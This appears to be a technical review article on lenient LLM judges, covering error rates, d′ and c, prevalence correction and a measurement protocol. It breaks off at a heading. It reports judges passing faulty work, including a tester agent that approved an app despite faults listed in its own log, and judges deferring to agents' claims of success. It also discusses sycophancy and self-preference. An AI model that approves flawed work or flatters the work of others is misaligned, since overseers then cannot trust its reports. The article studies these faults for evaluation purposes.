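# Telling trained-in leniency in language-model judges apart from self-preference, position bias and real quality

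## What a lenient judge is, and what can be mistaken for one

A judge is a language model that someone asks to grade, accept or compare answers. Researchers and companies increasingly use judges to evaluate the output of other language models, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. Judges cost much less than human annotators, and people now use their verdicts to compute benchmark scores, select training data and provide the reward signal for further training. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. A judge is lenient if it tends to accept answers it should reject, or to score answers higher than they deserve, whoever wrote them.

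Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a case in an engineering post on building software with several Claude agents. One agent wrote a web application, and another tested it by clicking through it, then passed or failed the work. In early runs, the tester listed real faults in its log but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. An engineer read the logs to find verdicts they disagreed with and rewrote the tester's instructions accordingly. After several rounds, the grading became reasonable, although the tester still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

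The faulty work may have passed because of inherited leniency, which is leniency caused by training the model to be helpful or agreeable towards users. Another possible explanation is deference, which means moving a verdict towards a view someone has stated, further than their evidence warrants. The coding agent assessed its own work before handing it over, and the tester may have followed that assessment. Both agents were Claude, so self-preference, the favouring of one's own output over output of equal quality by another model, is also possible. The original instructions may have set a low standard. The tester may have been unable to see the nested bugs, but that hardly explains why it passed faults listed in the log. Or the application may have deserved to pass because its faults were as minor as described in the log. Position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears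 in the prompt, matters mainly when a judge sees several answers at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Single change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited leniency | Wrong answers pass whoever wrote them, and more of them pass after training for agreeableness | Regrade with a copy of the model that lacks that training |
| Deference | Verdicts follow an opinion stated in the prompt | Delete the opinion, or reverse it |
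| Self-preference | The judge's own wrong answers pass more often than equally wrong ones by others | Substitute another model's answers of equal quality |
| Position bias | The preferred answer changes with its place | Exchange the two answers |
| Prompt wording | The pass rate moves with the instructions | Reword the instructions, keep the answers |
| Inability to see the error | Wrong answers pass where the judge cannot find the fault | Supply a correct reference answer |
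| Real quality | High scores agree with independent labels | Check the same answers with a unit test or answer key |

These changes identify the cause of leniency less clearly than the table suggests. Stricter instructions can correct a lenient judge, as they largely did at Anthropic, even if the old instructions did not cause the leniency. The judge may have a trained tendency to be lenient, which the old instructions left alone and the new ones counteracted.

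Position bias and self-preference both occur in practice, and either can be mistaken for leniency. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges on its panel, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on a benchmark of paired answers when the order of the answers was swapped. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared each judge's scores with the average of a panel. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was strict towards every other model on one benchmark and generous only towards its own answers, so a judge can show self-preference without being lenient in general.

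Some cases fall between two rows. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of recordings of an agent operating a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions flipped 22.7% of verdicts, about three times the effect of any change to the screenshots. A judge that relies on this text will pass a failed run that ends with a claim of success. Calling this deference or a failure to read the screen is partly a matter of taste, but neither requires training in agreeableness.

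### Formats and ground truth

In pointwise grading, the judge scores or accepts one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers and chooses the better one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists another common format, in which the judge also receives a reference answer, which is useful when the judge may not know the facts.

A pairwise judge has to prefer one answer even if both are bad, so its choices cannot show whether it would have accepted either. Pointwise scores can hide differences that the judge is able to detect. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested both formats on 403 matched pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply used what the model knew about the user appropriately and the other did not. When five judges scored each reply separately, they gave the appropriate one the higher score in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. When the same judges compared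 the replies side by side in both orders, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time. Equal scores for a good and a bad answer are therefore weak evidence that a judge cannot tell them apart.

Calling a judge lenient requires verifiable ground truth, meaning a label for right or wrong that does not depend on any judge, such as a unit test, an answer key or expert annotation. Producing these labels can take a lot of work. Sun and colleagues had three people independently label each of their 1,019 recordings and two senior reviewers settle the disagreements, which took roughly 800 hours. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used a less laborious method for 600 question-and-answer pairs. They gave each judge the verified answer, and where at least 90% of their 60 judge set-ups agreed on a verdict, they used the majority verdict as the label. This is probably harmless for easy items, but a mistake shared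 by nearly all the judges would have produced a wrong label.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a judge grades 200 answers, half of them right.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 right answers | 90 | 10 |
| 100 wrong answers | 30 | 70 |

The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 90%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 70%. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is always 1 minus the true negative rate, here 30%. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured a high true positive rate together with a low true negative rate in real judges, and they call this combination "agreeableness bias". The term refers to the pattern of errors, whatever its cause.

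Not all published studies measure leniency the same way. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define it as the proportion of a judge's errors that are false accepts. In the table above, 30 of the 40 errors are false accepts, so leniency is 75%, but a judge that made only four errors, three of them false accepts, would also score 75%. They report that detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. This means that false accepts made up a smaller share of the errors, but it doesn't show what share of wrong answers the judges accepted.

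The headline number that most evaluations print, the share of answers accepted, is less informative still. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write out what it contains. If θ is the true share of right answers, H the true positive rate and F the false-accept rate, then

expected share accepted = θH + (1 − θ)F.

With H = 0.9 and F = 0.3, the judge in the table accepts 60% of a set in which only 50% of the answers are right. A perfect judge would also accept 60% of a set in which 60% are right, so only labelled answers can separate false accepts from real quality. A judge with a substantial false-accept rate need not inflate every result. By the formula, this one overstates quality when fewer than 75% of the answers are right and understates it when more than 75% are right, because its false rejects then outnumber its false accepts.

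### Sensitivity and criterion

A high false-accept rate can itself arise in two ways. The judge may be unable to tell wrong answers from right ones, or it may tell them apart tolerably well and accept on thin evidence. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It supposes that every answer yields some amount of evidence that it is right, that right answers tend to yield more than wrong ones, and that the judge accepts whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two kinds of answer on this scale. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With acceptance as the "yes" response, the formulas that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use become

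d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

where z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) about −1.28. A lower c means more leniency.

Take the judge from the table as judge A and add two more invented judges, who grade the same 200 answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
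|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| C | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60% | 0.52 | +0.26 |

For A, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.3) is −0.52. Their difference, taken before rounding, gives d′ = 1.81, and minus half their sum gives c = −0.38. Judge B has the same accuracy and d′ but the opposite criterion, so A is lenient and B is strict. Judge C accepts as many wrong answers as A, but it is not lenient, because it also rejects half of the right answers. It can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Stricter instructions might help A but would do little for C, which needs more ability or a reference answer.

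Real models show the same separation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models audit restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, and attached increasingly elaborate accounts of the checks that the recommending assistant had supposedly made. When the evidence carried no label saying which restaurant it described, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 between the shortest and the longest version. Sensitivity stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, so the judges had not become worse at spotting errors. They had become stricter, and rejected 60% of the correct recommendations instead of 39%. (Chen and colleagues count the rejection of an error as a "hit", which reverses the sign. Their c of −0.94 falling to −1.58 is, with acceptance as the "yes" response, +0.94 rising to +1.58.)

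If a judge accepts every right answer, z is infinite, so analysts usually add half a case to each cell of the table before computing either measure. The criterion also depends on the mix of examples in a benchmark, as Dong and colleagues point out, so comparisons should use the same items. A low c is not always a fault, because when nine answers in ten are right, the threshold that minimises errors is below zero. The formulas also assume that the evidence for right and for wrong answers is equally spread out. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. When spreads are unequal, a judge that only shifts its threshold can appear to change its d′ as well. The usual remedy is to collect confidence ratings, which trace the trade-off between H and F at many thresholds.

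### From agreeable assistant to soft grader

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example conversations. Next, preference training teaches it to produce the preferred of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a separate reward model fitted to people's choices, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs themselves. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A saved copy of the model at any stage is called a checkpoint.

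Assistants acquire sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, somewhere in this sequence. The usual explanation is preference training. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) showed that people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how optimisation could magnify that preference. This explanation is not settled, because *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three open model families and found sycophancy largely in place by the end of SFT. Some deference may begin even earlier. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every base model tested already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, whereas giving up an answer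 because a user objects arose mostly in later training. A judge that follows a stated opinion may therefore not have learned to do so as an assistant.

A judge may inherit leniency from conversational training because the same weights produce its friendly replies and its grades. Training that makes approval more likely in conversation changes those weights, and a verdict is itself a reply to someone's request. Some indirect evidence supports this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm reduced their accuracy and increased sycophancy, so training that changes a model's manner can change other behaviour too. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activations they had pushed towards acting. This shifted the models' criterion, or threshold for acting, with no significant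 change in sensitivity. The task was deciding whether to act, not grading, but the result shows that training can shift a threshold with little effect on sensitivity.

Inherited leniency is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but it is not established. A model could learn to be agreeable only when a user has something at stake, and a grading prompt often includes no such user. Leniency also varies by task. In *CyclicJudge*, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another. This is evidence against a fixed tendency to approve, but it isn't decisive, because scores relative to a panel's average cannot reveal leniency that the whole panel shares.

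Attributing leniency to helpfulness and sycophancy training therefore requires evidence of three things. First, on answers with verifiable ground truth, the judge must show a low criterion, along with a d′ high enough to show that it can tell right from wrong. Second, the leniency must persist when other explanations are ruled out, which means testing the judge on answers by other models, in both orders, with several wordings of the instructions, no stated opinions, and errors that it can demonstrably find. Third, the leniency must change when the training changes, in copies of one model that differ in nothing else. Comparing finished products from different companies cannot meet this third condition, because they differ in size and data as well as training method.

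## Fourteen models checking feedback on student code

Jain and colleagues found what they call agreeableness bias in a study of 14 models. In the task, a high-school student has written a Python program that fails its tests, and a model comments on particular lines to help the student fix it. People had to read the comments because unit tests can show that the program is broken, but not whether a comment about it is right, and many different comments may be right.

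The 366 programs came from 69 assignments. Each of the 14 models commented on every program, then judged the comments from all 14 models, including its own. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so all are well behind the models of late 2026. Each judge received the assignment, the failing program, the test results, and the commenting model's corrected program and comments. Its instructions were to list the student's mistakes, compare them with the fix, and then call each comment valid or invalid with a short reason.

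Human experts labelled every comment by six of the writers. An earlier dataset covered GPT-4, and labelling the other five took about 200 person-hours. The standard was generous: a comment counted as valid if it identified a problem, proposed a fix, suggested a tidier style or merely explained the code. It was invalid only if the advice was wrong or referred to code that the student had not written.

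| Writer | Valid comments | Wrong advice | Refers to code that isn't there | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 788 | 83 | 40 | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 833 | 32 | 8 | 95.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,142 | 82 | 6 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 953 | 54 | 12 | 93.5% |
| Qwen Coder Plus | 830 | 61 | 3 | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 974 | 50 | 22 | 93.1% |

In total, 453 of the 5,973 comments were invalid, or about 7.6%.

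Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. Some models with high Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, still rejected only a small share of the invalid comments.

The judges also tended to miss the same invalid comments. Only 2% of the invalid comments were rejected by all 14 judges, and 26% or 29% were rejected by none (Jain and colleagues give both figures). When no judge rejects a comment, the cause may be something other than leniency. The judges may all be unable to detect the error, or the expert may have labelled a sound comment as invalid.

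### Why rare errors hide leniency

A hypothetical judge with rates exactly at the reported bounds, 96% and 25%, can be compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rates were measured. The hypothetical judge may not match any of the 14 models.

| | Illustrative judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 96% | 83.8% |
| True negative rate | 25% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy when 92.5% of comments are valid | 90.7% | 81.5% |
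| Share it reports as valid when 92.5% are | 94.4% | 81.0% |
| Share it reports as valid when 50% are | 85.5% | 65.2% |
| d′ | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| c | −1.21 | −0.45 |

The illustrative judge passes three in four invalid comments. At the natural mix, it is still about 91% accurate and overstates the writer's quality by only two percentage points, because few comments are invalid. When half the comments are valid, the same judge passes 85.5% of all comments and its accuracy drops to 60.5%. At the natural mix, the judge that catches more invalid comments is also the less accurate of the two, and a program that accepted every comment unread would be more accurate than either, at 92.5%.

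Strictness can distort a score as badly as leniency can. The largest error by any single judge in the study was an underestimate of 17.6 points, for the writer Qwen Coder Plus. The judges' estimates for that writer ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, and the human figure was 92.8%.

The two judges differ in how readily they accept, but hardly at all in discrimination. Using rates of 98% and 15% instead of 96% and 25% would not change this much, since a judge with those rates would have a d′ of 1.02 and a c of −1.55.

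A d′ of about 1.08 is also low in absolute terms. With a neutral criterion of zero, such a judge would accept about 70% of the valid comments and reject about 70% of the invalid ones. Moving the threshold there would catch many more invalid comments but would also reject about 30% of the valid ones. When 92.5% of comments are valid, this would reduce overall accuracy. The criterion that minimises total errors at this d′ is about −2.3, which means accepting nearly everything. The low criteria in these data are therefore a fault only if accepting an invalid comment does more harm than rejecting a valid one, as it probably does for a beginner who follows the advice.

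### Correcting the reported share

If a judge's two error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect from its total. In Jain and colleagues' notation, the earlier formula for the share p of answers accepted is

p = g·v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻)

where g is the true share of valid comments, v⁺ the judge's true positive rate and v⁻ its true negative rate. Solving for g gives

g = (p + v⁻ − 1) / (v⁺ + v⁻ − 1).

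For the illustrative judge, (0.944 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) recovers the true 92.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and identifies it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval and a rule for deciding which answers to label.

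The correction is most sensitive to small errors for the judges that need it most. The denominator here is 0.21, so any error in the numerator grows almost fivefold. If the judge's true positive rate were 98% instead of 96%, the corrected share would be 84.5%. If it were 94%, the corrected share would be 102%, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns about small denominators. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a denominator of 0.37, so its corrected estimate would be more reliable, even though its raw estimate is much further off.

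Small labelled samples make the corrected estimate even less certain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a difference between two experimental conditions, with 48 labelled cases in each, and obtained an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found about 20% of the fault patterns in a deployed transaction agent. If such a judge reports no faults, the formula has no detections to correct, and the report puts no limit on the true number.

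#### Voting and regression

Jain and colleagues tried two ways of combining all 14 judges. One, a simple majority vote, initially had a maximum error of 14.8 points across the six labelled writers. Part of the error came from missing verdicts, which could not count towards the eight votes a comment needed. About 9.7% of verdicts were missing because judges returned malformed output or misquoted the comment they were judging. Matching the quoted text more loosely cut the missing verdicts to 3.5% and the maximum error to 4.8 points.

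The minority veto calls a comment invalid when at least four of the 14 judges do. It lowered the maximum error to 2.8 points, and missing verdicts barely affected it. But it rejected only 30.9% of the invalid comments, against 19.2% for the majority vote, while accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. Its estimate of the share of valid comments is still nearly right because the valid comments it rejects almost cancel the invalid ones it accepts. The estimate would be 93.5% for a true share of 92.5%, by the equation above, but 82% for a true share of 50%. The threshold of four was chosen using the human labels, so a set with a different mix of errors would need new labels and a new threshold.

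The regression applies the equation to every pairing of judge and writer at once. It uses the 196 accepted shares from these pairings to estimate 42 unknowns, one valid share for each writer and two rates for each judge. It fits these values to the observed shares, with a penalty for departing from the human labels where they exist. It worked best with the heaviest penalty on errors in the true negative rates. Without any labels, the estimates took on the judges' bias and were off by up to 15.8 points. With labels for one writer, the regression did as well as the best vote, and with labels for five, its maximum error fell to 1.2 points.

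That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because calibrating on five writers leaves only one to test on. The 1.2 is therefore an average over six tests of one writer each. The writers are also so alike in quality that guessing each one is as good as the average of the other five would miss by only 2.3 points on average. But that guess would miss GPT-4, the weakest writer, by 7 points, and even the regression's worst split with four or five labelled writers beat the best vote, so the regression does get real information from the verdicts.

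Both the formula and the regression assume that a judge's rates stay the same whichever model wrote the comments. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and their labels give a reason to doubt it. About a third of GPT-4's invalid comments refer to code that isn't there, compared with 3 of 64 for Qwen Coder Plus. If invented code is easier to spot than bad advice, the same judge will have a higher true negative rate on GPT-4's comments. Self-preference would also break the assumption. The data and code are public, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's page at the National University of Singapore, so others can compute the rates separately for each model that wrote comments. Those estimates would be imprecise. Claude 3 Opus produced only 40 invalid comments, and a true negative rate of 25% measured on 40 items is uncertain by about 13 points either way.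 It would be safer, but more expensive, to label some output from each new model under evaluation, as one of the methods in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* requires.

### Do other judges accept too much?

The 14 judges are old models, and they were tested on only one task, student code. Four studies from 2026 give some idea of how far the pattern extends. In three of them, most of the judges' errors were wrong acceptances, while in the fourth a judge was too strict.

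Sun and colleagues tested newer models on recordings of agents operating a computer, of which 43% were successes and 57% failures. Having so many failures makes a judge's leniency easy to detect. Accepting an unfinished task was the most common error for all 27 judges and made up two thirds of all errors. Even for the strongest judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by about two to one. A few, including Claude Haiku 4.5, made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances.

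In their harder subset of 284 recordings, the mix of items can hide strictness instead. Seventy per cent of these runs failed, so a program that rejected everything would be 70% accurate. Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge, scored 69.7%. It accepted about 70% of the successes and caught about 70% of the failures, which makes it far more useful than a program that rejects everything, even though their accuracy is nearly the same. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.8% of the successes and caught 1.5% of the failures, so it was lenient and also had almost no ability to tell the two apart.

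*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The judges received the correct answer with each answer they graded, and a program determined the true label. Wrong acceptances made up 60–65% of the three best judges' errors. How lenient this makes them depends on the share of answers that were wrong, which varied between the benchmarks. If 80% of the answers were right, for example, a judge with 89.5% accuracy and that split of errors would accept about a third of the wrong answers and reject about 5% of the right ones.

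Faulty labels may explain part of this result, which otherwise looks like good evidence of leniency because a reference answer should make most errors visible. When the program could not extract a final answer from a solution, it marked the solution wrong, so a judge that read the answer correctly would appear to have accepted an error. The best judges all stop at about 88% accuracy on an easy science benchmark that only requires matching a multiple-choice letter. Faulty labels would produce such a ceiling, though Laddha and colleagues do not attribute it to them. They also describe a failure that has little to do with readiness to approve. With more room to reason, one small judge fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on a set of mathematics problems, mostly because it followed the student's plausible steps to a wrong answer.

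Zhu (2026) avoided doubtful labels in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* by constructing the answers. Each of 15 science questions had a checklist of ten facts. Zhu assembled 210 short answers that included some of the facts and often replaced the missing ones with distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that assert something else. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which facts each answer contained. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, it credited 10.4% of the absent facts and missed 0.1% of the present ones. In 84 of its 85 errors, it credited an absent fact.

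One answer about refrigerators said that expansion cools the refrigerant but never mentioned a valve, and the judge credited it with the fact about the expansion valve. A teacher might do the same for a student who plainly understood the subject. Of the 85 errors, 25 were on five of the 130 checklist lines, which suggests that the wording of some lines invites a generous reading, in addition to any general tendency of the model.

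*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) is the exception. It used GPT-4o to grade answers about South Korean fire-safety law against official replies from the fire agency, and compared the judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's own answers with human ratings. Two people rated the answers independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88. The judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of the answers. On 10.8%, the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted, and on only 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. The judge was therefore strict even towards its own model's work. The prompt asked whether an answer was correct and sufficiently comprehensive compared with the official reply, and the judge tended to mark answers down for containing more detail than a short official reply.

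The published rates from these studies allow a direct comparison in terms of d′ and c:

| Judge and task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use | 91.1% | 88.9% | 2.57 | −0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5, computer use | 95.5% | 79.2% | 2.51 | −0.44 |
| GPT-4o, computer use | 96.8% | 69.0% | 2.35 | −0.68 |
| GPT-4o, fire-safety law | 85.0% | 96.8% | 2.89 | +0.41 |
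| Claude Haiku 4.5, computer use | 80.9% | 87.2% | 2.01 | +0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, science facts | 99.9% | 89.6% | about 4.3 | about −0.9 |

The science values are approximate because they rest on a single wrong rejection. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show the same pattern as in the student code, with similar sensitivity but different criteria. The criteria for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 change sign between tasks. GPT-4o was lenient about computer use and strict about law, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly strict about computer use and lenient about science. The tasks differ in their prompts, reference material and kind of error, so the comparison cannot isolate what changed the criterion. Like Gemini 3 Flash's scores in *CyclicJudge*, these results are evidence against a judge having one fixed level of leniency, though here leniency is measured against labels rather than a panel's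 average. Over-acceptance is common enough to expect in a new judge, but its size has to be measured on each task.

### Measuring leniency on known wrong answers

The strengths and weaknesses of these studies suggest the following protocol.

1. Collect wrong answers that a careful reader could believe. In an earlier version of Zhu's test, judges matched the true scores almost perfectly and left no errors to study. Don't select the answers that judges are already known to accept, since that builds the result into the test.

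2. Match every wrong answer with a correct answer to the same question, similar in length and style. Wrong answers alone cannot distinguish a strict judge from one that rejects everything. Matching also prevents the judge from succeeding through surface cues. Zhu did this by giving each fact a distractor of similar length on the same topic.

3. Use about as many wrong answers as correct ones, and enough of both. With a false-accept rate near 30%, 100 wrong answers give a margin of about 9 points either way and 400 give about 4.5. Finding 400 wrong comments at the natural rate in the student-code data would mean labelling more than 5,000. Several answers to one question tend to share their errors, so compute the intervals by resampling whole questions.

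4. Have two people check the labels independently, and spend most of the effort on answers labelled wrong. Suppose that 925 of 1,000 answers are valid and the annotators mislabel 2% of those as invalid. About a fifth of the "invalid" pile is then sound, and a perfect judge would appear to have a false-accept rate of 20%.

5. Find out whether the judge can see each error. In a separate session, ask it to solve the problem itself or to say what is wrong with the answer. Report the false-accept rate for all the wrong answers and again for the ones whose error it can identify.

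6. Fix the grading prompt in advance, because wording alone can move the criterion. Remove the author's name and any opinion about the answer, and take the answers from models unrelated to the judge.

7. Report the true positive rate, the false-accept rate, d′ and c together, with the number of unreadable verdicts. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) computed d′ and c for 14 judges from just these two kinds of error. Unreadable verdicts can matter more than the errors themselves: counting them as mistakes would raise the error rate in Zhu's test from 4.7% to 18.3%.

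### Causes that error rates cannot separate

Even a perfect run of this protocol would measure how lenient a judge is but not explain why. All 14 judges in Jain and colleagues' study were already trained as assistants. Because the study didn't vary helpfulness training, it can't show whether that training contributed to the result.

Several features of the task could have produced similar numbers. The prompt presented the comments as a teaching assistant's work, which may have encouraged the judges to defer to them, although it also warned that the comments might be invalid. The worked example in the prompt opened with a comment classified as valid. Each judge also saw the writer's corrected program, and if that program looked right, the comments attached to it may have looked right too. The judges' d′ was only about 1, so part of the result must also come from their inability to see the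 errors. Self-preference can explain little of it, since eight of the 14 judges had written none of the labelled comments.

Jain and colleagues did not include a base model, which would have been an informative comparison. If a base model could follow the grading instructions and accepted as many invalid comments as the assistant trained from it, with the same sensitivity, then training in agreeableness would not explain the assistant's leniency.

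## Judging prompts that make the same model stricter or more lenient

Prompt wording is the easiest of these other causes to test, because a researcher can rewrite the grading prompt without changing the model's weights. If the verdicts change, training cannot explain the difference.

### Sixty judging designs

Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten reasoning models, three grading prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judge designs. Each judge marked the same 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, which were to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. The base prompt was a minimal instruction. The short in-context prompt added some guidance and four examples, and the long one had detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples.

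Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. The leniency rate was 81.3% with the base prompt, 73.3% with the short one and 52.4% with the long one. These rates are shares of the judges' errors, not of the wrong answers. By the same measure, a GPT-5 judge in *KCSAT-ML* (2026) would have a leniency rate of 73%, yet it wrongly accepted only 0.5% of 70,431 solutions to mathematics problems.

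The rate can also fall because a judge starts rejecting correct answers. Multiplying the published error totals by the leniency rates recovers both kinds of error. Each single-model figure in the table comes from 1,200 verdicts per prompt.

| Judge | Leniency rate, base → long prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 81.3% → 52.4% | 330 → 249 | 76 → 226 |
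| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.6% → 28.9% | 19 → 22 | 4 → 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71.0% → 28.2% | 22 → 22 | 9 → 56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% → 40.9% | 32 → 18 | 16 → 26 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 64.0% → 13.8% | 16 → 4 | 9 → 25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.4% → 96.8% | 74 → 61 | 2 → 2 |

With the long prompt, wrong acceptances fell by a quarter and wrong rejections tripled. If wrong rejections had stayed at 76, the leniency rate would have fallen only to about 77%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell by 54 points even though it accepted three more wrong answers. For gpt-oss 120b, however, the fall reflects fewer wrong acceptances.

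The criterion, c, depends on how many of the 600 answers were right. If half were right and the ten models are treated as one judge, c rises from −0.32 to −0.02 and d′ falls from 3.8 to 3.5. Assuming 30% or 70% instead changes the levels, but c still rises by about 0.3. The long prompt therefore made the judges stricter, though by less than the leniency rate suggests.

Part of the change may come from a stricter standard for what counted as correct. The long prompt required the judge to check that the final answer matched the verified one and then that the reasoning was sound, and a single critical error made the whole response incorrect. A response that reached the right answer by a faulty argument could therefore pass under the base prompt and fail under this one. Of the 150 additional wrong rejections, 125 were on items whose label came from the judges' own majority verdict, and some of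 these may be correct applications of the stricter standard. The instructions, procedure and examples all changed together, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Reasoning effort made little difference, with leniency rates of 69.2% at the default setting and 66.9% at the low one.

Changing the prompt hardly affected Gemini 3.7 Flash's judgments. Over all three prompts, 208 of its 214 errors were wrong acceptances, about twice as many as any other model made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this may be something close to self-preference, since Google made both the judge and the model that wrote the answers. It could equally be general leniency, or the two models could share misconceptions that make the same wrong answers look equivalent to the verified ones. Only one model wrote the answers, so there isn't enough data to distinguish these explanations.

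A small crossed design would distinguish general leniency from favouritism. Gemini 3.7 Flash and several other judges would grade wrong answers to the same questions, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and by other companies' models. If Gemini 3.7 Flash accepts twice as many as the other judges do, regardless of which model wrote them, it is lenient in general. If the excess appears only on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, that rules out general leniency and leaves favouritism or a misconception that the two Gemini models share.

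### Longer accounts of the work

In their restaurant study, Chen and colleagues kept the grading instructions fixed and varied the material that came with the recommendation. Across 19 tasks, they used four levels of detail for the account of the work, from no account to one that covered every requirement and included a claim that the requirement the wrong recommendation broke had been rechecked. The judge always saw customer reviews that exposed the error, and in half of the trials each review was labeled with the restaurant it described. The study produced 4,551 readable verdicts.

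The judges rejected correct recommendations more often as the account became more detailed, and each step up in detail raised the odds of rejection by 44%. A judge inclined to defer should instead accept more when the account claims that everything has been verified. Without labels on the reviews, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when there was no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Claude Opus 4.6 moved only from 22% to 30%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%. In every condition, each model caught at least 94.7% of the errors, and the models named the requirement that was broken in 98% of all these catches.

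In about 60% of the wrong rejections without labels, the stated reason was that the judge could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding labels eliminated that complaint and cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two thirds. It is reasonable for a judge to reject what it cannot check, so missing information can look like a strict criterion. Missing information does not explain all the wrong rejections, because even with labels, Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 25% to 65% as the accounts grew, and Gemma 3 27B's rose from 5% to 30%.

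The result applies to errors that the judge can see. Detection was nearly perfect, so the study could hardly have measured a small change in sensitivity. A judge may well accept an elaborate account when the evidence against it is hard to find or absent.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

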